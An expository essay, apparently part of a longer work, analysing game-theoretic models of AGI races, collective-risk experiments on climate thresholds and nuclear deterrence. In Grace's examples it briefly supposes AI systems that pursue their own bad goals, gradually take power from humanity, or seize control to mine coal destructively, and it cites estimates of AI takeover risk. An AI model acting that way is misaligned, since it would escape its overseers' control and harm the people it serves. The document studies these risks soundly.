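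Suppose a government loses 3 units of value by scrapping some missiles. A peaceful government would gain 5 from the mutual restraint that followed, while an aggressive one would gain 2 from a rival that had relaxed its guard. Only the peaceful government would scrap the missiles, so doing it would convince a rival that the government was peaceful. If the aggressive government stood to gain 4, it would scrap them too, and the rival couldn't tell which kind of government it faced. A convincing signal must therefore involve a loss greater than an aggressive government would gain from deception but smaller than a peaceful one would gain from mutual restraint, and sometimes no such signal exists.

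Offensive realists, a group of international relations scholars, think that states must assume the worst about each other and will therefore compete even if all of them are peaceful. Other scholars think that peaceful states should always be able to find a way to signal their intentions. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. That counts against the most pessimistic view, but participants in an experiment don't risk their country's survival when they trust a stranger.

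A government can also help its rival feel safer. Schelling compares this to two partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. Similarly, a country might gain by improving its rival's warning system, or by visibly limiting its own ability to attack by surprise. According to Jervis, some American analysts in the late 1950s and early 1960s argued that both sides would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. In Bostrom's imagined world, no such protection would be possible, so a country could reassure its rival only by giving up its own ability to strike first. If it had misjudged that rival, it would be destroyed.

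## Racing for a prize when everyone would share the disaster

A country that wins by striking first survives, but some technologies could kill the winner of the race along with everyone else, as the atomic bomb would have done if it had ignited the atmosphere. Researchers who have used mathematical models to study a race to build powerful AI disagree about whether the risk of a shared disaster would stop rivals from racing. It seems that a bad enough disaster should, because the winner would not live to enjoy the prize.

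### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works with probability equal to that team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

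A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Even a benevolent team would have a high *e* if it expected its rivals to use AI badly.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so every team chooses this level of safety. If *µ*/(*en*) is more than 1, they all choose full safety.

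Armstrong and his coauthors also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. With *µ* = 2, so that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
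| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and more teams usually do. Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities also raises the risk. A team that learns it is weak realizes it can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead. The risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Either of the other two cases, in which each team knows only its own capability or everyone knows all of them, can be the riskier one. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56 percent in the first case and 42 percent in the second.

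Extra teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With *µ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues still think that merging teams would usually help more than dividing them, and that building trust between teams would also help. Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for a real race, so the model is useful for identifying what raises the risk but not for estimating how high it is.

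### How the shared loss cancels out

The finance scholar David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He models two rivals, such as the United States and China, that are both close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other side, the chance of ruin is 10 percent whoever deploys, and ruin is worth −1,000 to each side. Going first is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −91. Going second is worth −100, because the follower runs the same risk and never gets the prize. Both sides would much prefer that neither deployed, which would be worth 0 to each, but each also prefers going first to going second, by 9. If ruin were worth −1,000,000, going first would be worth −99,991 and going second −100,000, so the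 difference would still be 9. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

In general, let *π* be the chance that the AGI is safe, *V* the prize, *S* the follower's share of it, *D* the loss from ruin and *I* the cost of deploying. The two payoffs are

first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

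If deployment in the example also costs 1, going first beats going second when the prize is worth more than about 1.1. But deployment is better than nobody deploying only if the prize is worth more than (1 + 100)/0.9, or about 112. Tan calls the range between 1.1 and 112 the "suicide region", where a developer deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. Doubling the loss from ruin raises the upper limit to 223 but leaves the lower one at 1.1, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring anybody.

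Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account because a country that holds back can expect to survive. The size of the disaster would matter a great deal if the follower in the AGI race escaped it. Going second would then be worth 0, and no one would want to go first unless the prize exceeded 112.

The probability of disaster still affects the decision to race, even though the size of the loss cancels out. With a prize of 10 and a cost of 1, going first is better as long as the AGI has more than a 10 percent chance of being safe. Some people hope that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would persuade the rivals to slow down. Tan predicts that it would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. That follows if the warning shot only convinces developers that ruin would be worse than they had thought. But if it convinced them that ruin was more than 90 percent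 likely, they would stop with these payoffs.

### Benevolent racers

In the example, benevolence removes the temptation to hurry. If each side counts the other's losses as its own and doesn't care who gets the prize, the total before the cost of deploying is −191 whoever goes first (9 for the prize and −200 for the expected ruin of both).

Developers again have a reason to race if each thinks it would be more careful than the other. Suppose a benevolent developer believes that its own AGI would have a 9 percent chance of causing ruin and its rival's would have a 10 percent chance. The total is then about −171 if the developer goes first and −191 if the rival does, so the developer should try to win even if it has no interest in the prize. If the loss from ruin doubles, the advantage of going first also doubles, from about 20 to 40.

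Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". In his model it equals *D* multiplied by the difference in safety. For a self-interested developer in the example, that is 10, which already outweighs the expected prize of 9. The people most worried about the disaster therefore have the strongest reason to race, if they believe they would be safer than their rivals. Developers on both sides can believe this, although at most one side can be right.

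### Making the winner pay or share

One of Tan's two proposals for closing the suicide region is to make the first mover alone liable for an unsafe deployment, so that this part of the cost no longer cancels out. Nobody would be left to collect the money after a catastrophe, so developers would have to post it in advance, for example in escrow, and would lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate.

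The liability must equal 2*D*, or 2,000 in the example, to make a developer deploy only when that is best for both sides together. Tan admits that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, but smaller sums also help. With a prize of 10, a liability just above 80 is enough to make going second more attractive than going first. With a prize of 100, the liability would have to be 890, and a developer who expected to dominate the world might be willing to pay that.

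The other remedy is to share the prize, perhaps through a "windfall clause" that redistributes the profits of successful AGI. With a prize of 10, going first would lose its appeal only if the follower received a share of about 44 percent. Preventing premature deployment for a prize of any size would require a share of almost half. Tan recommends combining sharing with liability, since sharing makes winning less attractive and liability penalizes recklessness. But both remedies require someone able to make the winner pay, and by then the winner might be the most powerful actor in the world.

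### When restraint is stable

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that the prospect of a large enough disaster *can* keep rivals from racing. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If they choose the same pace, each is equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss, *c*, from the added danger.

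When one country keeps to the baseline, the other gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating but loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If *c* is larger, they are in an assurance game, and mutual restraint is stable.

Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 0 and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 3. If the loss from ruin is 1,000, restraint becomes stable when acceleration raises the chance of ruin by more than 0.3 percentage points. An increase of 10 points would make *c* equal to 100, far more than the gain of 3.

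"Restraint" here means only not accelerating, since both countries keep developing AGI. The result also requires them to agree about the risk. If one thought *c* was only 1, it would accelerate whatever the other did, and the other would then be better off accelerating too.

Abraham and colleagues also consider two countries that choose again each round until AGI arrives and earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose each earns 2 a round if both are careful and 1 if both accelerate, while one that accelerates alone earns 3. Each threatens to accelerate for good if the other ever does. This threat can sustain restraint even if *c* is only 1, which is too small to make restraint stable in a single round. With the other numbers as before, the threat works as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below about 41 percent. Above that, the countries expect too few future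 rounds for the threat to deter them, so restraint could break down just as AGI came within reach.

### Where the models part

Tan and the RAND researchers agree that a country should race if its rival is certain to. In the RAND model, both countries suffer *c* once either accelerates, so *c* cancels there too, and the second country does better to accelerate. Tan and the RAND researchers disagree about whether the rival is certain to race.

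The payoffs in the first example, without the cost of deploying, make this clear. If both sides race, each has an even chance of going first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −100, −91 |
| **A races** | −91, −100 | −95.5, −95.5 |

Tan compares −91 with −100 but leaves out the 0 that each side gets if both hold back. Including it makes this an assurance game, in which A does better to hold back if B does. A should race only if it is more than 95 percent sure that B will. If the loss from ruin were 10,000 instead of 1,000, A would have to be more than 99.5 percent sure. So unless a country is certain that its rival will race, the size of the disaster has a large effect on whether it should race.

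Tan defends his comparison by arguing that the RAND researchers describe rivals deciding whether to start a race, while he describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That assumption is reasonable for two countries that have both nearly finished and cannot communicate, but much stronger for countries that are still years away. Tan expects that if a leader had reliable evidence that its rival could not deploy for a long time, it would stop racing and ask whether deployment was worthwhile in itself. But he adds that a laggard that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system, so here too information can make the race more dangerous.

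It also matters whether waiting lowers the risk. In Tan's comparison, the chance of ruin is 10 percent whoever goes first, so a developer gains no safety by letting the other win. But he also assumes that safety improves with research time, according to the formula *π* = 1 − *e*^(−*λτ*), where *τ* is the time spent, *λ* is the speed of learning and *e* is the mathematical constant (not enmity). If a certain amount of research time lowers the risk to 10 percent, twice as much lowers it to 1 percent. If A drops out and B, with no rival left, takes that extra time, second place is worth −10 to A, far better than the −91 it would get by rushing to be first. But A gains nothing by dropping out if B would have deployed on the same day anyway.

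In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose how careful to be, and a worse disaster makes them more careful. A prize of 10, a loss of 1,000 and nothing for second place correspond to an enmity of only about 0.01 on the paper's scale, because losing to a rival is so much better than ruin. With two teams and *µ* = 2, the chance of disaster is then 0 if no team knows any team's capability, about 8 percent if each team knows only its own, and 0.5 percent if every team knows them all. At full enmity, the last two figures are 33 and 42 percent. The loss doesn't cancel here because a team that wins by cutting its precautions creates a danger it could have avoided.

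The incentive to race also depends on what the side that finishes second gets. Racing is pointless if a follower can copy the winner's technology cheaply or share in its benefits, and Abraham and colleagues list a possible second-mover advantage among the things that would change their results. But coming second could also be much worse than getting nothing. Suppose the winner of a successful race would conquer the other side, which would lose 500. This greatly increases the trust that restraint requires. A must now be at least 72 percent sure that B will hold back before doing the same, up from 5 percent. Both sides holding back is still an equilibrium in the table above, however, so the game does not become a prisoner's dilemma.

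### Whether there is a race to win

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, thinks the arms-race picture gets the incentives wrong. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observes that people all over the world don't need a treaty to avoid eating sand, because eating it is in almost nobody's interest. If a kind of AI would ruin whoever built it, people might still build it by mistake, but they would have no economic incentive to do so. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, adds that one party can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of a race to build AI may be the AI itself.

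Tan's equations give the same answer when ruin is certain, since going first then only adds the cost of deploying. The difficult cases are those where the prize is large and ruin is possible but not certain. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, works out how likely ruin has to be. If winning is a gain of *W* and ruin is a loss of *D*, racing against a rival that holds back is worthwhile only if the chance of ruin is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50 percent if ruin is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and about 1 percent for the prize of 10 and loss of 1,000. Above the threshold, the race is an assurance game. The essay points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more, so by their own estimates mutual restraint could be stable.

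The essay quotes two people who think restraint would fail anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a few months' lead could become permanent, so the incentive to break out of any agreement and the fear of others doing so would be too strong. Hunter Ash argues that a country can keep nuclear weapons unused to deter attack, but building a superintelligent AI is the same act as "firing" it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. The essay replies that the assurance game never becomes a prisoner's dilemma, however bad losing is. That is correct but answers only part of the worry, because a country that fears a crushing defeat may need far more assurance than its rival can give, as the conquest example showed.

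*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) treats racing as the dominant strategy for AI developers. It cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This is good evidence that armies copy each other's weapons under pressure, but poor evidence about how rivals act when they would share the disaster, because a Russian drone harms Ukrainians and not Russians. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that the United States and China would sabotage each other in a single round of play, even though cooperation would produce the most growth. But Root assumes a prisoner's dilemma, so the result can't establish whether the real situation is one.

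Another reply, which Grace attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that attempts to slow AI down would mainly hold back the most careful developers and leave the outcome to reckless ones. This is another example of the saviour premium. The argument is strong if the rival will deploy anyway and is actually less safe, but much weaker if the rival is hurrying mostly because the careful developer is.

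Grace lists valuable technologies that people have delayed or avoided, to show that technologies are not unstoppable. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, though countries have no explicit agreement against it. These cases undermine the claim that economic pressure always gets a technology built, but they are less useful as a guide to AGI, because no government believed that a strep vaccine would let a rival dominate the world.

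Companies and countries are racing, but that does not show that racing is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city does not have a good reason to pull harder just because its neighbors are pulling. The comparison works best if the soldiers would attack only the city that let them in. If they would go on to destroy every other city too, a city that left its own horse outside would be no safer, which is Tan's point.

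People may also disagree about how large the prize is and how likely the disaster is. Grace mentions that advanced AI might bring very long lives, so a delay could deprive the present generation of its chance at them. A leader who valued that chance as much as he feared ruin would race against a restrained rival at any risk below 50 percent. A smaller disagreement could also lead to a race. Suppose one government puts the chance of ruin at 10 percent and the other at one in a thousand, while the prize is still worth 10 and the loss 1,000. The second government expects to gain about 9 by deploying alone, so it will race whatever the first one does. If the first government knows this, it can't hope for mutual restraint and will race too, although it expects to lose 95.5 by doing so.

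## Small contributions to a disaster nobody wants

In the race to build AGI, a single developer could cause the disaster. Other disasters would take millions of people, each contributing too little to matter alone. They may all dislike the result and even foresee it, but they also care about their money and careers.

Grace's comparison with eating sand covers technologies that would clearly ruin whoever used them. She is also the main author of *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), an analysis from the research group AI Impacts that considers technologies whose dangers are uncertain, distant or shared. It concludes that people with normal values would often have reason to use them, even knowing the risk.

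### Two reasons to take the risk

One reason people contribute to a disaster nobody wants is that most of the harm falls on others, which economists call an *externality*. In Grace's example, a client can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The client believes that AI lawyers pursue bad goals of their own and that humanity is gradually losing power as resources pass to such systems. The client cares about this, but hiring an AI lawyer for one case adds very little to the problem and saves $9,900.

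Suppose that 100 million such choices would make extinction certain, and that each adds equally to its probability. A client who valued their own life at $10 million would give up about ten cents' worth of safety by hiring the AI lawyer, so a client who is merely averse to extinction would take the savings. But with 8 billion people at risk, the same choice would cause 80 deaths on average. A benevolent client would pay for the human lawyer even if they valued each of those lives at only $124.

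Grace's other example is a developer who can deploy the largest model yet or try to call off the project. The developer believes that models will become an existential threat at some unknown size, and sees only a 1 percent chance that this model is the dangerous one. Calling off the project would severely set back the developer's career. If the setback took away a tenth of the career's value to them, stopping would be worthwhile only if they valued humanity's future at least ten times as much as the career. They value it highly, but not that much. This developer's contribution is not small by any impartial standard, since a 1 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

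The second reason is that others will act anyway. If the developer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that someone else would deploy an equally dangerous model, calling off the project reduces the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. To justify that choice, they would have to value humanity's future 100 times as much as their career.

Better intentions help with the first reason more than with the second. A benevolent client counts everyone's losses, so they aren't tempted to save money at other people's expense. But if they are convinced that others will use AI lawyers enough to destroy humanity anyway, they will expect that paying $9,900 more would save nobody. A sole decision-maker has no one else who would take the risk anyway, but can still be tempted to gain at other people's expense.

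The excuse that others will act anyway also fails if each additional use makes the disaster a little more likely whatever others do. It works if somebody else would take the same action instead, or if the total harm is already enough to cause the disaster. Bostrom makes a similar point about scientists who say that someone else will make a dangerous discovery if they don't. If their work had no effect on when the discovery came, it would be a waste of time and money, and they should stop for that reason.

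Grace expects situations like these to be common if advanced AI does pose a risk of extinction. The disaster might come decades after the decisions that caused it, and people usually care much less about strangers in the future than about themselves now. As evidence, she notes that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it. Many also say that humanity's long-run survival doesn't matter to them in itself. And a dangerous system may serve its owner well at first. A coal company could profit from an AI that single-mindedly mined coal, although the AI might eventually gain enough control to mine it destructively.

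The argument about delay depends on how soon people expect the disaster. A developer who expected the dangerous model to kill everyone within a year would be accepting a 1 percent chance of their own death. That would deter many people who would ignore the same risk to later generations.

### "Worse global warming"

In Bostrom's "worse global warming," a great many people have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect devastates civilization. Unlike his "safe first strike," this type of vulnerability does not require an actor powerful enough to cause that devastation alone.

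He imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours, with 15 or 20 degrees Celsius of warming by 2100 instead of about 3. Fossil fuels might also have been cheaper and more plentiful, and clean energy harder to develop. The gases might have built up for a long time without much visible effect before temperatures suddenly rose. People would have burned fuel for the same reasons as now, to travel, heat their homes and make a living.

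Earth's history makes this scenario unlikely. Bostrom notes that the air contained about ten times as much carbon dioxide in the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago, as it does today. If the climate had been that sensitive, complex life would probably have had great trouble evolving. A more realistic danger would be a substance that hardly exists in nature. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, are also powerful greenhouse gases. Industry could have found them far more useful than it did, and their effect on the climate could have been severe but delayed.

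### How much more altruism would help

Changing people's motives does little against "easy nukes" because a few attackers are enough to cause a disaster. Bostrom doubts that it would help more against disasters of the present type, even though they need widespread participation. He imagines an action, open to almost everyone, that saves anyone who takes it a fraction *X* of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. If *X* were zero, few people would do it, but he thinks a gain of less than 1 percent might tempt half of humanity.

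Suppose the tipping point is a gain of 1 percent, and a great moral improvement doubles it to 2 percent. A gain of 1.5 percent, which would have caused disaster before, is now safe. But a gain of 0.5 percent was already safe, and a gain of 3 percent still destroys civilization. Doubling altruism therefore averts disaster only if the gain is between 1 and 2 percent.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely that is. If the gain could be anywhere from 1 to 100 percent of income, with each tenfold range equally likely, doubling people's altruism would prevent about 15 percent of these disasters. To prevent half of them, people would have to be willing to give up 10 percent of their income.

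The starting figure of 1 percent is a guess. Bostrom considers it consistent with how little most people give to global charities, but concedes that people may sacrifice much more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do good. People who believe that even a tiny contribution is wrong would be harder to tempt, whether or not they are right. Greater altruism could also help indirectly, by making society more cooperative and increasing support for stronger government. Someone who would not give up 2 percent of their income alone might vote for a law requiring everyone to do so, because only the law would make them safe.

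### Groups that could lose their savings

Economists and psychologists have tested how people behave when their small contributions together determine whether a disaster happens. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game that many later researchers adapted. Each of six players started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had not contributed, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the version.

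Most groups missed the target. Even when the risk was 90 percent, only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated this version.

Whether missing the target hurt players financially depended on the risk. A fair share was €20, so players who all contributed it would keep €20 for certain. If nobody contributed, each player would have €4 on average at the 90 percent risk, €20 at the 50 percent risk and €36 at the 10 percent risk. Groups facing a 10 percent risk therefore did better financially by ignoring the target. Only the 90 percent version is relevant to good intentions, because all the players in it could have been much better off by reaching the target, and about half the groups still failed.

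In that version the game resembles an assurance game. If the other five players have contributed €20 each, the sixth does better by contributing €20 and keeping the other €20 than by giving nothing and keeping €4 on average. But nobody can reach the target alone, so a player who expects the others to give nothing should give nothing too.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how people behave without a known target to aim for. In the experiment, 400 German students played in groups of ten. Each student began with €31 and could contribute up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every group member 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold number, everyone in it lost €15. Before deciding, students proposed a group total and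 pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

In some groups the threshold was 150 chips. In others a computerized spinning wheel set it only after everyone had contributed, with every value from 100 to 200 equally likely. In half of the groups of each kind, the size of the loss was also uncertain, between €10 and €20.

Eighteen of 20 groups avoided the loss when they knew the threshold, but all 20 groups facing an uncertain threshold suffered it. Sixteen of those had contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the other four had at most a 20 percent chance. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

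The return on a single chip explains most of this. If the threshold is 150 and the group is about to contribute exactly that many, a student who withholds a €1 chip loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the group's total is in that range, the same chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays. The buyer spends €1 to gain 20 cents, although the chip is worth €2 to the group. The uncertain threshold turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Each student would keep €30 if everyone bought every chip, compared with €16 if nobody bought any, but each would rather leave the expensive chips to the others.

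Greater concern for others would help here. A student who cared about each of the other nine students' money a little under half as much as their own would buy the €1 chip, as long as the group's total was already at least 100. Below 100, another chip doesn't make disaster less likely unless others also give more. When only the threshold was uncertain, groups contributed 77 chips on average, so even a benevolent student who foresaw this would have been right not to buy the expensive chips. The students' low expectations of each other could therefore keep well-meaning students, as well as selfish ones, from preventing the disaster.

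In Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, the two economists varied how uncertain the threshold was. If it may lie anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, one more chip reduces the expected loss by €15/*w*. The chip's net cost is 95 cents, so it pays for itself only if *w* is no more than about 15.8. The results, from 500 students in groups of ten, changed at about that point:

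| Where the threshold could be | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly and appear to come from the same groups, so they are not an independent replication. The three middle rows are new and fit the theory well. A slightly wider range was enough to stop every group from reaching safety.

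### Later experiments

In these experiments students chose only once. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups play ten rounds, so that members could respond to each other. The 240 participants, at an Australian university, played in groups of six. Each started with $40 and lost 90 percent of whatever they had left if the group's contributions missed the threshold. Groups had a 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss when they knew the threshold was $120, and a 42 percent chance when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240.

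Selfishness does not explain that whole difference. The model Hurlstone and colleagues use predicts that self-interested players facing the uncertain threshold would contribute only about $11 between them, but the groups contributed $101. Contributing about $107 would have maximized a group's expected earnings and still left a 56 percent chance of disaster. These groups cooperated almost as well as they could, and usually faced disaster because complete safety would have cost them all their money.

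Some other groups learned halfway through the game that the threshold was between $108 and $132. Their chance of success was 61 percent. This improvement over 42 percent could easily have been luck, because there were only ten groups of each kind. The average group would have been certain of success if each member had contributed another $2, but only two of the ten groups contributed enough to be certain. A vaguer warning, that the threshold was between $84 and $156, did not help.

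Hurlstone, White and Newell followed this with a much larger experiment in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 people in 150 groups of five. Uncertainty about the threshold did not significantly reduce contributions when the threshold averaged 100 tokens, half of what the group had, but it did when the threshold averaged 150. This qualifies the earlier findings. People may cope with not knowing where the danger begins if avoiding it requires fairly little of them, and fail when it requires a lot.

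Uncertainty about a real danger may also be harder to remove than the uncertainty in these games. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), a theoretical paper that counts the spread of AI among such dilemmas, points out that some uncertainty persists because people who benefit from public confusion maintain it, so science alone would not remove it.

### Talk, pledges and sanctions

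Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments could communicate, but communication helped only when they already had good reason to keep their word. In 2012, 98 percent of students with a known threshold contributed at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, groups proposed 166 chips on average, pledged 158 and contributed 77. Students told the researchers they had chosen their proposals to encourage others to give.

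Even when the threshold was known, two groups failed, each because a single member contributed far less than promised. The other nine members of each group kept their pledges or came close, but everyone lost €15.

Communication helped more in an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, which Hurlstone, White and Newell review. The software made three players in each group of six contribute heavily for three rounds while the other three gave nothing. Groups that could not communicate stuck to this unequal pattern. When players could announce what they intended to give, the richer ones signaled that they would make up the difference, the poorer ones trusted them, and groups were much more likely to avoid disaster. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups also did better when players could share their mood and expectations. This had no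 effect on genuine free riders, but cooperative players were more willing to keep contributing when their group had fallen behind.

Manfred Milinski and Stefania Innocenti exposed some groups of six to simulated extreme weather during the game to test the hope that smaller disasters will make everyone take the large one seriously. Repeated damage did not reliably increase cooperation, according to the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection*. Some players held back and left the fair-minded ones to make up the shortfall, so a warning can alarm people without settling who should pay.

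Barrett and Dannenberg recommend using sanctions instead of relying on fear of the disaster. Their model is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out CFCs. It restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, so staying out cost more than it saved, and each country wanted to join as long as the others did. Neither of their experiments tested sanctions, so the case for sanctions rests on theory and on this treaty. The comparison with AI or the climate is also uncertain, since replacing CFCs was a far smaller task than replacing fossil fuels.

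### From students' savings to extinction

The Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* reports that Milinski is convinced the game correctly represents the basic interaction at climate conferences. For extinction, the experiments do establish that people can understand a danger, all want to avoid it, discuss it beforehand and still bring it about, as Barrett and Dannenberg's students did in all 20 groups.

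We cannot infer from the experiments how often it would happen with everyone's lives at stake. A sensible person may gamble with €15, because losing it is merely disappointing. Barrett and Dannenberg also set aside €20 for each student so that nobody would leave with less money than they came with. And the students only failed to pay for safety, whereas users of a dangerous technology would actively add to the harm. Bostrom suspects people would give up more to avoid doing that.

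Other differences made cooperation easier in the laboratory. The groups had at most ten members, who could see what everyone had pledged. The loss came within the hour and fell on the players themselves, so the experiments leave out the long delays and the harm to future strangers that Grace considers very important. The players also all believed the experimenters about the danger, while in real life people argue about whether there is one.

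A larger loss could change the result completely. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, raising the loss from €15 to €95 would make it worth buying every chip if the others did, even with the widest range of uncertainty. Extinction is an incomparably greater loss, but how much it affects a decision depends on how many people share that decision. Suppose that a harmful activity will certainly cause extinction if everyone continues it, and that each reduction lowers the chance in proportion. One person who stops lowers the chance by one in 8 billion, which is worth about a tenth of a cent to someone who values their life at $10 million. A country with 1 percent of the world's people and 1 percent of the activity could lower the chance by one percentage point, saving an average of 800,000 of its own 80 million citizens. A government that believed in the danger might therefore limit the activity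 just to protect its own people, but the same concern for survival would hardly affect what any of them did privately.

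## Nuclear deterrence and the record of near accidents

Nine governments have nuclear weapons, and each has strong selfish reasons to avoid a nuclear war. None has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. The period since then is the longest real test of whether people who dread a catastrophe will avoid causing one, but it tests fear more than good will because governments have relied mainly on deterrence.

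Deterring an attack means preventing it by threatening a response that the attacker would regret. If the threat works, the government that made it never has to carry it out. Deterrence requires only that each side wants to survive and thinks that the other could, and might, retaliate.

### Weapons that survive the first blow

To carry out its threat, a government needs a *secure second-strike force*, one that could survive a surprise attack and still do unacceptable damage in return. Submarines at sea are the best example, because an enemy can't easily find them. Hardened silos, mobile launchers and bombers that can take off within minutes serve the same purpose.

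Such forces stabilize a crisis by removing the advantage of striking first. In the earlier example of a safe first strike, a government did better to attack if it saw more than a 2 percent chance that its rival would attack. Suppose both sides now have secure forces, so that striking first brings a loss of 98 whatever the rival does, and suffering a first strike still brings a loss of 100. A government then gains by striking only if it is more than 98 percent sure that its rival is about to attack. It can also wait when a warning looks doubtful, because its submarines will survive if the warning proves true.

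Both superpowers gave up part of this benefit. Their silos were in known places, so they prepared to launch their missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's could arrive. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes less, which would leave a president minutes to decide. Leaders want the weapons always to work when ordered and never to go off otherwise, but measures that make retaliation more certain tend to make a mistaken launch more likely. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never dilemma".

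### Kavka's paradoxes

Deterrence may require a government to intend something terrible in order to prevent it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a "special deterrent situation", in which a defender correctly believes four things:

- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack, the defender must probably intend to retaliate against innocent people.
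- This intention would very likely prevent the attack.
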